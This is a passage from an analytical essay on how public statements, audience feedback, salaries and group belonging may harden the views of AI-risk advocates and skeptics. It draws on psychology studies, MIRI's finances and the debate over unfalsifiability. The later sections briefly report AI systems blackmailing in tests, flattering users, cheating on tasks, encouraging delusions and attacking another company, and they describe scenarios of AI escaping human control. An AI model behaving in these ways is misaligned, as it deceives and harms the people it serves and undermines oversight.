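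Salamon and Rayhawk's most striking evidence was an experiment by Freedman and Fraser, in which a volunteer asked homeowners to put up a large, ugly "Drive Safely" sign. Only 19% of those approached for the first time agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a three-inch version two weeks earlier. Nearly half of those who had only signed a petition to "keep America beautiful" agreed. Salamon and Rayhawk applied the lesson to themselves, warning that anyone who works for a cause and chooses words to win over donors or recruits may start to believe what allies want to hear.

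They suggested many remedies, without recommending any of them. Some reduce the pressure, such as speaking anonymously, having tenure, or telling people in advance that one often changes one's mind. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, whom they quoted, rarely signs petitions any more, even for causes he supports. Other remedies compensate for the pressure. Someone who spends a lot of time with people who expect a technological singularity might distrust her own impressions on the subject, or go back to the raw data and work out her view again. They even mentioned getting comfortable with lying, so that one doesn't feel a need to believe one's own false statements.

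In 2021 one of them added a note at the top of the post saying that a large majority of priming studies had probably failed to replicate, though the author had not looked into this in depth. Priming is the idea that trivial, unrelated experiences can sway people's judgement, and the post had presented consistency effects as closely related to it. The author still used many of the remedies and found them helpful, but told readers not to treat the studies as a reason to believe in them.

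The studies that the post describes in detail are about commitment and need to be judged separately. In one of them, Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment, people paid $1 to call a dull task interesting later rated it more favourably than people paid $20. The 39-laboratory replication described in the previous section found little evidence that free choice mattered, which counts against Salamon and Rayhawk's claim that people are especially prone to believe what they said without pressure.

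Some newer evidence supports their advice to start again from the raw data. In *Sticky Models*, Grass, Schirmer and Siemers (2025) gave people information in stages and found that their final explanations stayed close to their early ones, but only among participants who put less effort, measured by time, into revising than into forming the first explanation. Those who took longer may have been more careful people. But the result suggests that some stubbornness comes from not redoing the work, and a busy campaigner or columnist could redo it without giving up a public role.

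### What different commitments cost to withdraw

Anonymity is of little use to people whose job is to persuade the public, but advocates and skeptics can choose how firmly to commit themselves. No study has measured how hard it is for them to withdraw each kind of statement, so the order below, from easiest to hardest, is a judgement.

A hedged post is the easiest to revise. *Cached Selves*, for example, needed only a two-sentence note to withdraw the scientific support and keep the advice.

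A published p(doom) is harder to revise than a view stated in words, since anyone can compare two numbers. Hinton gives a range of 10–20%. A move to 25% would look like ordinary updating, but a fall to 1% would be news, and campaigners who cite him would have to stop.

People who sign an open letter cannot edit it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gary Marcus signed it. A signatory who has second thoughts must ask for removal or announce the change, and the other signatories may see either as desertion. But people sign letters for different reasons, so they have some room to reinterpret what they signed. In 2026 Marcus was open to a temporary pause, which is consistent with his having signed the letter, but nobody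 can tell from the two statements whether signing influenced his later view.

A public claim that a method has reached its limit is even harder to revise, because every new model gives someone a reason to ask about it. LeCun's verdict on large language models is an example. His company depends on an alternative, so changing his mind would affect his colleagues as well as his reputation.

A view is probably hardest to revise when it is the title of a book. Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with no probability attached, and people repeat the claim whenever they mention it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* also states its conclusion in the title, but it is an essay and its wording is more flexible. They count electricity as a normal technology, so they could concede that AI will have enormous effects and still keep the title.

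A commitment can be hard to withdraw and also hard to refute. Nothing could prove Yudkowsky and Soares's title wrong until someone builds a superhuman AI, whereas a sufficiently capable language model could prove LeCun wrong much sooner. Ranking commitments by how hard they are to withdraw also doesn't show whose views have hardened. People who are already certain are more likely to choose an uncompromising title, so their certainty may have come before the commitment.

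### A hardened belief or an unadmitted one

Suppose a risk advocate said 40% in 2023 and still says 40% in 2026, despite evidence that should have lowered the figure. She may believe it, in which case her view has hardened, or she may privately think 15% and prefer not to say so. A skeptic who has said 2% throughout could also be sincere or secretly worried.

It matters to listeners whether an advocate's view has hardened or she has softened without admitting it. If it has hardened, she reports her belief honestly but gives contrary evidence too little weight. If she has softened, she may have weighed the evidence quite well, but the figure she gave in public no longer reflects what she thinks. Trying to persuade her would then be pointless, because she already agrees and needs a less embarrassing way to say so.

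The experiments contain something like each case. The unsure person in Falk and Zimmermann's model knows that the evidence now points the other way and hides it. Tetlock and colleagues' participants seem closer to hardening, because even their private notes became one-sided, although some may have been rehearsing for the conversation. Tetlock also told Beck about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move toward an audience's view and return to their own when the audience is gone. If an advocate's estimate falls as soon as nobody is watching, her belief has not hardened.

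Researchers could test this by comparing anonymous forecasts with named ones. They might ask a group of prominent advocates for their p(doom) by a specific date, randomly assigning half to answer under their own names and half to answer anonymously. If the named answers averaged 40% and the anonymous ones 25%, some advocates would probably be giving higher numbers than they believed. The same survey of skeptics might average 2% for named answers and 8% for anonymous ones. Researchers would need to repeat the survey over several years, because a gap in a single year could mean either that people's views had softened or that they had exaggerated from the start. If the two averages matched, the public figures would probably be sincere, but taking a public position could still have hardened their views. To detect that, researchers would have to compare them with people who had seen the same evidence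 and never taken a public position.

People would have to believe that they were anonymous. Deutsch and Gerard's partitions were meant to hide who had given which answer, but many students did not realise this. Prominent people in a small field would have more reason to worry about being identified. Anonymous estimates are also not necessarily better. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, people who expected no questions thought less carefully than people who had not yet taken a position and expected a stranger to question them.

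### When a record helps

The tendency to stick to an earlier statement can also protect a good judgement. Deutsch and Gerard told one group of anonymous students, who wrote nothing down, that they were a team competing for theatre tickets. These students made 12.5 errors on average, about twice as many as students who were not in a team. The experimenters did not test whether writing down their answers first would have protected team members, but doing so greatly reduced errors among the other students. Someone who publishes a forecast before joining a pause group or becoming a regular on the skeptics' podcasts likewise has a record of what she thought before her new colleagues could influence her.

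A dated record also makes it harder for people to misremember their past views. A commentator who once expected AI progress to stall by 2025 can sincerely remember having been less definite, but if the prediction is on record, the commentator or a critic can point out the mistake. People who know this may choose their words more carefully, though they may also defend those words harder once they are published.

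Whether a correction damages someone's reputation depends on the audience. In Falk and Zimmermann's model, observers take any change of mind as proof that the speaker never knew the answer. This makes sense if some people know the answer from the beginning, but nobody began by knowing for certain what advanced AI will do. An observer who understood this might trust a commentator more for revising a view in response to evidence. Salamon and Rayhawk hoped for something similar when they advised readers to think of themselves as people who change their opinions through conversation and reasoning.

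An audience that admires open-mindedness may still dislike a particular change of mind. If a pause campaigner lowered her p(doom) to 2%, skeptics would probably praise her honesty, but the people who come to her rallies might feel let down.

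## What audiences, money and fellow campaigners reward

Supporters might resent a retraction, and their reactions to other posts can also influence what a commentator writes next. Suppose a pause campaigner gets 40 likes for a post explaining why her p(doom) is uncertain and 900 for one accusing the labs of gambling with children's lives. She will probably write more posts like the second. A risk skeptic may likewise find that a careful account of safety engineering gets little notice while a joke about doomsday cults spreads widely. After a few months, each has published dozens of statements that an interviewer could ask about, and has to believe them, find reasons for them or quietly drop them.

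Audience capture is the drift of a commentator's views toward what followers reward. Popular writers tend to illustrate it with striking stories. Gurwinder's *The Perils of Audience Capture* describes Nicholas Perry, a violinist who praised veganism on YouTube to almost nobody. Perry later found a large audience by filming himself eating, and his viewers demanded more and more. They may have changed what he did on camera, but they can't explain why he stopped being a vegan, because he gave it up, citing his health, before they arrived.

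### From likes to beliefs

The best evidence that social rewards change what people express comes from Twitter. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of them had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and the rest about an airline that dragged a passenger off a plane.

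Brady and colleagues compared the likes and shares each user's outraged tweets received on one day with how much outrage the user expressed the next day they tweeted, allowing for the user's followers, usual output and feedback on other tweets. When feedback for outrage doubled, users expressed 2–3% more of it the next day they tweeted. Someone who usually wrote ten angry tweets a day would write about a quarter of a tweet more. They argue that such effects can add up over time and that public figures may see their feedback rise by far more than double.

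Two of the study's other results suggest caution in applying it to veteran commentators on AI. The longer people had been tweeting, the less recent feedback affected them, perhaps because they had already adjusted. Feedback also had a weaker effect on negative tweets in general than on outraged ones, and among less political users it had no effect on negative tweets in general. A prediction of extinction may express fear more than blame, so the study is more relevant to a campaigner who calls lab executives criminals, or a skeptic who calls campaigners frauds, than to someone whose p(doom) is rising.

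Because these comparisons could not show that likes caused the outrage, Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as possible. Some participants saw nine outraged tweets among the 12, and their odds of choosing outrage on the first try were about five to one. The others saw only neutral tweets and at first preferred to post neutral ones. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes and both groups learned to choose it more often, but the likes had less influence on people who had seen the outraged feed.

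So likes can change what people post, at least when they are told to pursue likes. Other group members' posts can also influence them, even before anyone has liked anything. A newcomer to a pause group or a skeptics' forum could pick up its tone on the first evening.

Politicians are closer to professional advocates than the average Twitter user. Schöll, Gallego and Le Mens, in *How Politicians Learn from Citizens' Feedback*, studied 1.5 million tweets by Spanish members of parliament over three years and found that they paid more attention to the issues that earned them likes and retweets. Formentin (2025), in *Feedback dynamics in Politics*, studied the tone of about 1.6 million tweets by members of parliament in the UK, Spain and Greece. He predicted the average tone of British members' tweets from their previous tone and from the retweets that positive and negative messages had received.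 His errors were about 13% smaller than if he had assumed the tone never changed.

That is weaker evidence for a feedback loop than it sounds. Formentin reports a correlation of 0.42 between tone in one period and tone in the next. With a correlation that low, a model that ignored retweets and predicted a return toward the average tone would beat the no-change rule by roughly 16%. Retweets may improve the prediction, but this comparison does not show that they do.

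Formentin also worked out what would happen if the loop ran by itself. Leaving out a constant, his equation is

next tone = α × current tone + k × previous tone,

where α measures habit and k measures how strongly the audience's reaction pushes the tone further in the same direction. If both are positive, a burst of anger dies away when α + k is below 1 and grows until it reaches the limit of the scale when α + k is above 1. With α at 0.5 and k at 0.2 it fades, while with k at 0.6 it takes over. His estimates for the politicians fell in the stable region. If commentators on AI are similar, applause would shift their tone by some amount and then stop shifting it.

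Followers can also make a camp look more extreme without changing anyone's views, by gathering around the people who already say what they like. *Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?* (2026), a study of news outlets and climate politics, found that one political group of users was about four times as likely as another to post tabloid articles. According to the paper, the results are consistent with audience capture, but they show audiences dividing rather than editors adapting to them. A list of the most-followed voices on AI risk could become more extreme in the same way over a few years.

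None of this shows a change in belief. Brady and colleagues measured the expression of outrage, not the emotion, and suggest that social media may separate the two. Psychological research on the "saying-is-believing" effect comes closer to showing one. In its standard experiment, which *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* describes, people read an ambiguous description of someone, learn whether their listener likes that person, and slant their own account to match the listener's view. Later, their memory of the person is slanted the same way.

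Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, tried this with a larger audience. Fifty-seven students at a Japanese university (51 were included in the analysis) each read ambiguous reviews of a laptop and described it in a message to six other students, who had supposedly already rated it either well or badly. Some participants read that the six had similar hobbies and goals, and others that the six had little in common. After a ten-minute puzzle, the participants wrote down their own impressions.

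In a small study by Liang and colleagues, participants slanted their messages toward the group's opinion only if they saw the group as close-knit and trusted its judgement. Their own impressions later leaned the same way, though their memory of the reviews showed no such bias. The researchers measured trust at the end instead of assigning it, so people who already leaned toward the group's view may have reported more trust in it. Still, the result suggests that people are more likely to persuade themselves when they address a united audience they trust. A campaigner who writes for a pause group's members, or a skeptic who appears on a podcast whose listeners share his opinions, is more likely to have such an audience than someone who argues with strangers.

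### Salaries, donations and companies

Commenters who argued about Eliezer Yudkowsky's pay put it at $600,000 a year, and the tax filings bear them out. MIRI is a tax-exempt nonprofit, so it has to report what it pays its leading staff. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects the figures, which exclude a smaller sum for benefits:

| Year | Contributions to MIRI | Expenses | Net assets at year's end | Yudkowsky's pay | Soares's pay |
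|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.6 million | $7.7 million | $9.6 million | $149,829 | $129,935 |
| 2021 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million | $29.6 million | $166,490 | $129,916 |
| 2022 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million | $23.8 million | $188,233 | $166,575 |
| 2023 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million | $19.7 million | $573,477 | $206,615 |
| 2024 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million | $15.2 million | $599,970 | $236,614 |

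The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Form 990* (2025), MIRI's own copy of its 2024 return, gives the same net assets.

Contributions to MIRI fell every year after 2021, so donors were not paying it more for turning from technical research to warning the public. Yudkowsky's pay tripled in 2023, after that change, and the timing could raise suspicion of a financial motive, but MIRI was living mainly on money it had received earlier. At the 2024 rate of loss, its remaining assets would last about three years, so it may face more pressure to please donors in future than it did in the years the table covers.

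Yudkowsky's large salary also came too late to explain his opinions. He had already been warning about AI for many years when he earned $103,120 in 2014 and $125,000 in 2018. The larger salary could still make those opinions more expensive to abandon. Yudkowsky says a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, separately from his salary, partly so he would feel freer to speak or change his mind. Soares used to be a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could presumably return to the industry, where lab researchers often earn more than he does.

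Organisations also give money to others that share their views. Cause IQ's *Program areas at Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a $200,000 grant from MIRI to the Center for AI Policy in December 2023. A group that depends on a few like-minded funders has a small audience to satisfy, even if thousands of people follow it online. The most alarming message doesn't necessarily raise the most money, though. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, had revenue of $13.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, nearly nine times MIRI's revenue. But METR is an evaluator, not a campaign group, and may attract different donors.

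Skeptics' earnings are harder to look up because private companies and newsletter writers do not have to publish their income. Anyone can check Soares's salary, but not what Ed Zitron or Gary Marcus makes from subscribers. This makes risk advocates an easier target for accusations about money, whichever side is better paid.

The largest potential gains are probably in company shares. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize accepts that he stands to profit from his views far more than Yudkowsky does, though he says he formed them before he had that financial interest. Yann LeCun also has a business reason to defend his technical forecast, but the investors and customers of AMI Labs will test it, and he will lose money if he is wrong. His belief that AI won't wipe out humanity is less closely tied to the company. A law that halted the training of large language models might even help AMI Labs, which uses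 a different method.

### People who campaign for nothing

Dissonance theory predicts that a volunteer who gives up her weekends to hand out leaflets about extinction will become more convinced of the cause because she is not paid. A paid campaigner who has doubts can tell herself that she is doing it for the salary, but the volunteer may ease her discomfort by deciding that the cause must matter a great deal. Psychologists call this effort justification, meaning that people value something more because they worked or made sacrifices for it.

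Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment with $1 and $20 payments follows similar logic. The 39-laboratory replication of a related experiment weakens the theory behind the prediction that sacrifice deepens belief. However, it did not test that prediction, because its participants wrote a single essay rather than spending a year of evenings on a campaign.

Critics who point to Yudkowsky's salary and critics who point to volunteers' zeal rely on different predictions about the effect of pay. A good salary gives an advocate a financial reason to keep repeating a claim, whether or not she believes it. Dissonance theory implies that the salary also makes it easier for her to repeat the claim without believing it. If both are right, paid advocates should be more likely to hide their doubts, while volunteers should be more likely to persuade themselves that the claim is true.

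Volunteers also differ from paid staff in ways that complicate the comparison. Many were frightened before they joined, and they can leave easily. Suppose a group has 60 members who are certain of catastrophe and 40 who are unsure. Over a year, six of the certain members and 20 of the unsure ones leave. The share who are certain rises from 60% to 73%, though nobody has changed their mind. Surveys at the start and end of the year would seem to show members' views hardening.

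Many risk skeptics are unpaid too, including people who spend their evenings replying to posts about doom. Effort justification should affect them less, because they rarely travel to marches or disrupt industry events. But they still choose to do this unpaid, and they have the same need to feel that the time was well spent.

### Belonging and moral language

Barnett thinks that people overestimate the influence of money in this dispute and that friends and colleagues matter far more. A campaigner may have met her partner and housemates through a pause group and may talk mostly with people she knows from it. If she began to doubt the group's main claim, she might lose those relationships as well as her unpaid role. A skeptic who began to worry about extinction could likewise lose friends who regard that worry as a sign of gullibility.

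Groups also teach their members to describe the dispute in moral terms, and audiences encourage it. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites a finding by Brady and others that each word combining moral and emotional content raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cites research in which hostility toward the other side strongly predicted engagement. Advocates can call the labs "reckless" or "murderous", and skeptics can call the protesters a "cult" or their campaign a "grift".

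Moral language matters to belief because people may think that evidence should not change their moral convictions. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, reports that most participants did not oppose the uses of AI it asked about, but most of those who did said their views would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. Attitudes toward quite different uses were also correlated, which suggests that people may have been judging AI as a whole. The researchers also analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. In a summary carried by Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), they report that headlines moralised AI about as much as vaccines and genetically modified food, with the sharpest rise within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

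In a later task, participants who had moralised AI more were more reluctant to use it when it would have benefited them, so their survey answers seem to have reflected real attitudes. But people who say their view would never change might still change it when shown evidence against it.

These results concern the general public's opinions on uses of AI such as art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. They probably don't extend to risk advocates, whose case is about consequences. Chris, the London marcher, wanted a moratorium until people could train the largest systems safely, so he had named a condition that would end his opposition. An advocate would fit the pattern only if she kept demanding a halt after accepting that AI was safe. To treat both camps alike, researchers would also need to ask skeptics whether any evidence of danger would make them support a pause.

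The researchers have their own opinions about AI. Michael Inzlicht, who supervised Oldemburgo de Mello's doctorate and worked on the study, argues in Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* that practical worries cannot explain the opposition. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), a guest post for his newsletter, he called AI "normal technology", which is one of the positions in dispute. This does not invalidate the survey answers, but a risk advocate could fairly ask whether the researchers' views influenced the questions.

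Most of what is known about belonging in the protest groups comes from journalists. One account of Emma, the Pull The Plug recruit, is not enough to tell whether the other members' company has made her more certain. Interviewing recruits in their first week and again a year later, including those who had left, would give much better evidence.

### Critics with work to protect

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, members of a philosophy and psychology lab at Boston University, argue in a 2026 essay that AI threatens the income and status of people who make a living by writing, teaching and making pictures. They say these people are anxious and angry, and so accept weak arguments against AI that they would normally reject. They also say that writers and academics supply those arguments and get attention in return. In some circles, they add, opposing AI is seen as a sign of moral seriousness, so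 people who are in no danger of losing work also oppose it.

They test the charge on the familiar arguments that language models are too unreliable for serious work, ruin the environment and rest on theft. They estimate that a year of heavy use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for the average American's total footprint. They conclude that critics who present each query as a serious harm are misleading people, though they are more concerned about the industry's future growth. They are less sure about copyright, but think that argument gets more credit than it deserves.

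Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that finding a motive does not refute an argument, so they go through the arguments one by one. They also note that teachers and artists have seen the damage firsthand. A professor who has read a hundred machine-written essays has learned something about AI that an engineer may not know. The essay does not measure anyone's beliefs before and after AI threatened their work, so its explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

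It also explains people's views on catastrophe less well than their views on the technology. A translator who fears for her income could insist that machines will never translate well, or she could join a march to stop them, so her fear doesn't predict which camp she will join. Most of the arguments that Kumar and colleagues call weak come from capability skeptics and environmental critics, and their paper lists human extinction among the worries that deserve attention. LeCun, a risk skeptic, hardly fits their description, since his company would benefit if the right kind of AI succeeded.

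### Views that came before the audience

Audience capture cannot explain an opinion that someone held before they had an audience. Yudkowsky had his main fear long before he was famous, though an audience could still have made him more certain or discouraged him from mentioning an exception. Testing this would require comparing how confident he sounds in his early and late writings, and allowing for what happened in between.

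Followers can also reward restraint. In the second experiment by Brady and colleagues, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post them more often. A commentator whose readers value careful estimates has a reason to keep giving them. Some audiences enjoy criticism of their host. Inzlicht published a follow-up essay in which Oldemburgo de Mello questioned both his own position and that of AI's moral opponents, and Inzlicht told his subscribers that it was brilliant.

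Resigning from a lab can attract more attention than staying loyal to it, as Jacob Coxon found. A writer who disagrees with both camps may also stand out, and Barnett believes he is one of the few people who have studied the arguments for AI risk closely and still work to speed AI up. But when someone is known for independence, followers can come to expect it. A skeptic known for attacking other skeptics, or a campaigner known for criticising other campaigners, may find it awkward to say that the rest of their camp was right.

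## What advocates and skeptics do when events go against them

Critics of AI pessimists sometimes compare them to a doomsday group whose belief grows stronger after the predicted last day passes. If the comparison is sound, events cannot correct advocates who have argued themselves into too much confidence, because every failed prediction would make them surer. Critics who make the comparison usually have in mind *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group near Chicago that expected a flood. An archival study has since contradicted much of their account.

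### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. They told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. The psychologists Festinger, Riecken and Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. The psychologists wrote in their book that the group had made little effort to recruit anyone. When no saucer came, Martin wrote down a new message, which said the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. Members who had been turning reporters away then began to contact them. The psychologists concluded that committed believers who support one another will keep a refuted belief and try harder to spread it. Festinger published his theory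 of cognitive dissonance a year after the book.

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) checked this story against UFO magazines of the period and Festinger's papers, including a newly available box. He found that the group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. *When Prophecy Fails* says that none of the fifty or more people who received an August letter about the prophecy published it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September and a sequel in October. The psychologists' own notes describe followers working hard to convince five teenage boys that they were among the 144,000 who would be saved. In early December, followers spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery plot salesman who came to Martin's house. On 18 December they spent an hour and a half explaining it to an Air Force sergeant. The book treats the salesman's visit as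 part of a quiet period and the sergeant's as a sign of new zeal.

The group broke up soon after the flood didn't come. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a spaceman to pick her up physically. She went on to teach for decades as Sister Thedra, and her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings. According to Kelly, the volumes contain no defense of the flood prediction or of the message that cancelled it.

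The psychologists also influenced what they were observing. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Outside, he asked Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, to help him with his doubts. Laughead said he had given up nearly everything and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back in and announced that his faith had returned. Festinger noted that Martin brightened at once and started writing the message that God had spared the world. The group's sudden eagerness to share that message with the press was the book's main evidence that believers cling to a refuted prophecy.

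Kelly thinks the psychologists misled their readers deliberately. He has stronger evidence that they interfered than he has about their intentions, since the notes record what they saw, not what they believed when writing the book. But Festinger's two accounts are hard to reconcile. The 1956 book reports 33 people at the Michigan meetings, only eight of them heavily committed, while his 1957 book describes a group of 25 to 30 people who believed completely.

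Others think the theory could be right even if the story is wrong. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas calls Kelly's focus on recruiting too narrow and points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO beliefs in general. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, argue that the theory never predicted that believers would always become more fervent or stay that way. They cite a 1975 experiment in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later believed in his divinity more strongly. They also object to the 39-laboratory replication, which found that free choice made little difference to people's attitudes. They say participants in its low-choice group still felt fairly free, and two reanalyses found more attitude change among people who felt freer. However, people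 who already partly agreed with the essay may have felt freer to write it.

Festinger and his colleagues set five conditions for belief to grow after a failed prediction. The believer must hold the belief deeply, must have taken steps that are hard to undo, and must have the support of other believers. The belief must also be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believer must recognise that events have refuted it. Many AI campaigners meet the first three conditions. Hardly any meet the last two, because a forecast that AI will probably kill everyone at some point has no date by which it can be proved wrong.

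Groups that do name a day usually suffer when they are wrong. Kelly (2023), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, cites studies in which a Pentecostal group did not begin recruiting after its prophecy failed, a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less. Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, was more hopeful about such groups' chances. In his table of cases, he lists the Lubavitch Hasidim as surviving "quite well" and the Chen Tao group as surviving but weaker. Kelly disputes the general claim that such groups survive. He argues that scholars find surviving groups more easily than vanished ones, and that Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source said it was defunct.

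The failed prophecy is therefore weak evidence that AI pessimists will believe more strongly whenever they are wrong. It better supports the conclusion that people can give up a prediction tied to a date and keep the worldview that produced it. Martin continued to believe in aliens, but within two years she told a newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm.

### What a quiet year can show

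Events test some claims about AI much faster than others. Suppose that at the end of 2023 a campaigner put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2047 at 20%, and thought it equally likely to happen in any of the 24 years. If catastrophe is coming, there is a 21 in 24 chance, or 87.5%, that the first three years will pass safely. After three safe years her estimate should be

(0.20 × 0.875) ÷ (0.20 × 0.875 + 0.80) ≈ 18%.

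A campaigner whose estimate of the risk began at 95% should lower it only to 94% after three safe years. Those years should not change the estimate at all for anyone who thinks the danger will start only when AI surpasses human abilities, if AI has not yet reached that point.

Now suppose a capability skeptic is 80% sure that language models have reached their limit. He thinks there is a 5% chance that one will pass a certain test this year if he is right, and a 60% chance if he is wrong. If a model passes the test, his confidence should fall to

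(0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 25%.

A skeptic's prediction can fail within months. In January 2022 Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the end of that year, chatbots could correctly say that it does. His prediction was wrong, though he can still argue that giving the correct answer is not the same as understanding the physical world.

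Risk skeptics are harder to prove wrong than capability skeptics. A year without catastrophe is only a weak test of LeCun's claim that AI won't wipe out humanity, and if he is wrong, no one may survive to correct him.

Some advocates have offered dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, published *AI 2027* with several colleagues in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI systems might take over AI research and then escape human control. Its early chapters cover things anyone can check, such as coding benchmarks and company revenues. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument offers much less to check in the short term, because their book doesn't give a year for the arrival of superhuman AI.

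Risk skeptics' near-term forecasts can be just as easy to reconcile with unwelcome events. Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the most plausible risks from AI already have precedents, such as flattering users and cheating on tasks. They also expected a long period in which AIs could resist control only in some circumstances, which would give engineers time to notice and fix problems. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Barnett and colleagues could call this the intermediate stage they had described, while Yudkowsky and Soares could call it an early case of AIs pursuing aims that nobody had given them.

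### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about how training shapes an AI's motives should also make predictions about today's models, and that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory does not. They do not demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily companies could make such capable systems behave well, and then said their theory had been compatible with both.

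Barnett and colleagues compare this method to theology. Yudkowsky and Soares, they say, develop theories about enormously powerful beings that do not exist, rely on parables and long chains of abstract reasoning, and present solving the problem and extinction as the only options. Barnett and colleagues do not use "theological" to mean wrong, and they would not apply the word to flat-Earth belief, because it at least starts from observations.

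The two sides disagree partly about which AI behaviour counts as "alien". In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour that they say their theory predicts, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in tests and chatbots encouraging users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are thoroughly human and that such behaviour is rare. Nick Laing, the reader who found it hard to trust the motives behind the essay, thought the evidence weak but meaningful. He said many people would find some of the behaviour morally incomprehensible even in a human. Neither side has proposed a way to decide whether a given act is alien or human, so both can cite the same list as support.

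They also disagree about what a chatbot's good behaviour proves. Yudkowsky and Soares say that its friendliness reveals little about its motives, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that most imaginable motives for bringing cookies to the office are not generous either, yet without specific evidence nobody concludes that a coworker who brings them is a poisoner.

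Likelihood ratios show that both sides are partly right. Suppose a model with human-like motives behaves well in 99% of tests, and one with alien motives behaves well in 90% because its makers trained it to. A pass is then about 0.91 times as probable if the motives are alien (0.90 ÷ 0.99), which is weak evidence against alien motives. A failure is ten times as probable if they are alien (0.10 ÷ 0.01). It is therefore consistent to treat one act of blackmail as important evidence and one friendly reply as nearly worthless. However, about 24 independent passes cancel one failure, so it is inconsistent to count every failure and ignore every pass. Millions of conversations with the same model are far from independent, and much of the disagreement is about how many independent tests they amount to.

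Yudkowsky and Soares defend their lack of intermediate predictions by arguing that an outcome can be easier to foresee than the path to it. Nobody can predict how each molecule will move when an ice cube falls into hot water, but everyone knows the ice will melt. However, people trust that prediction because they have seen ice melt many times and have a well-tested theory of heat, while nobody has watched a civilisation build a superintelligence.

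An unfalsifiable claim may be true, but it leaves a lot of room for self-persuasion. Risk skeptics who trust engineers to fix each problem as it appears would face the same difficulty if they never said what would count as a failure. They could name one in advance, such as a dangerous behaviour that developers think they have removed but that returns in the next model in a form harder to detect. An advocate could say how many generations of increasingly capable models would have to go without such a failure before she lowered her estimate of the risk.

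### Scoring what people said

Two people have tried to check prominent skeptics' records. davegoldblatt (2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts that Gary Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Each model judged the claims against the evidence available in March 2026, and a further step reconciled their verdicts. By these verdicts, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he did best on specific technical criticisms of AI systems. davegoldblatt released the work as the *Marcus AI Claims Dataset*, so readers can check the verdicts themselves.

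The result is better for Marcus than his opponents might have expected, but it does not measure how well he predicts the future. A remark that a new model still makes things up is testable and usually true when he makes it, while a forecast that such models will never become reliable is much riskier. If he posts the remark fifty times and the forecast once, a simple count gives the forecast almost no weight. Using two models as judges reduces the effect of either one's mistakes, but they may share some, and both come from companies that Marcus criticises. He could fairly ask for human judges on at least a sample.

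In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu took the opposite approach and read a smaller number of predictions closely. Luu is a programmer who says he has no strong position on AI progress, no job at an AI lab and no special stake beyond index funds and a few start-up investments. He asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favouring hits or misses, read the posts it linked to, and discarded claims that were unfalsifiable or almost certain to be true. He found that Zitron had been wrong about nearly everything, in both finance and technology.

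Luu's longest example is a talk from November 2024 in which Zitron described Meta as a dying company and said that Google and Microsoft were forcing AI on their customers because they no longer knew how to grow. All three have since grown quickly:

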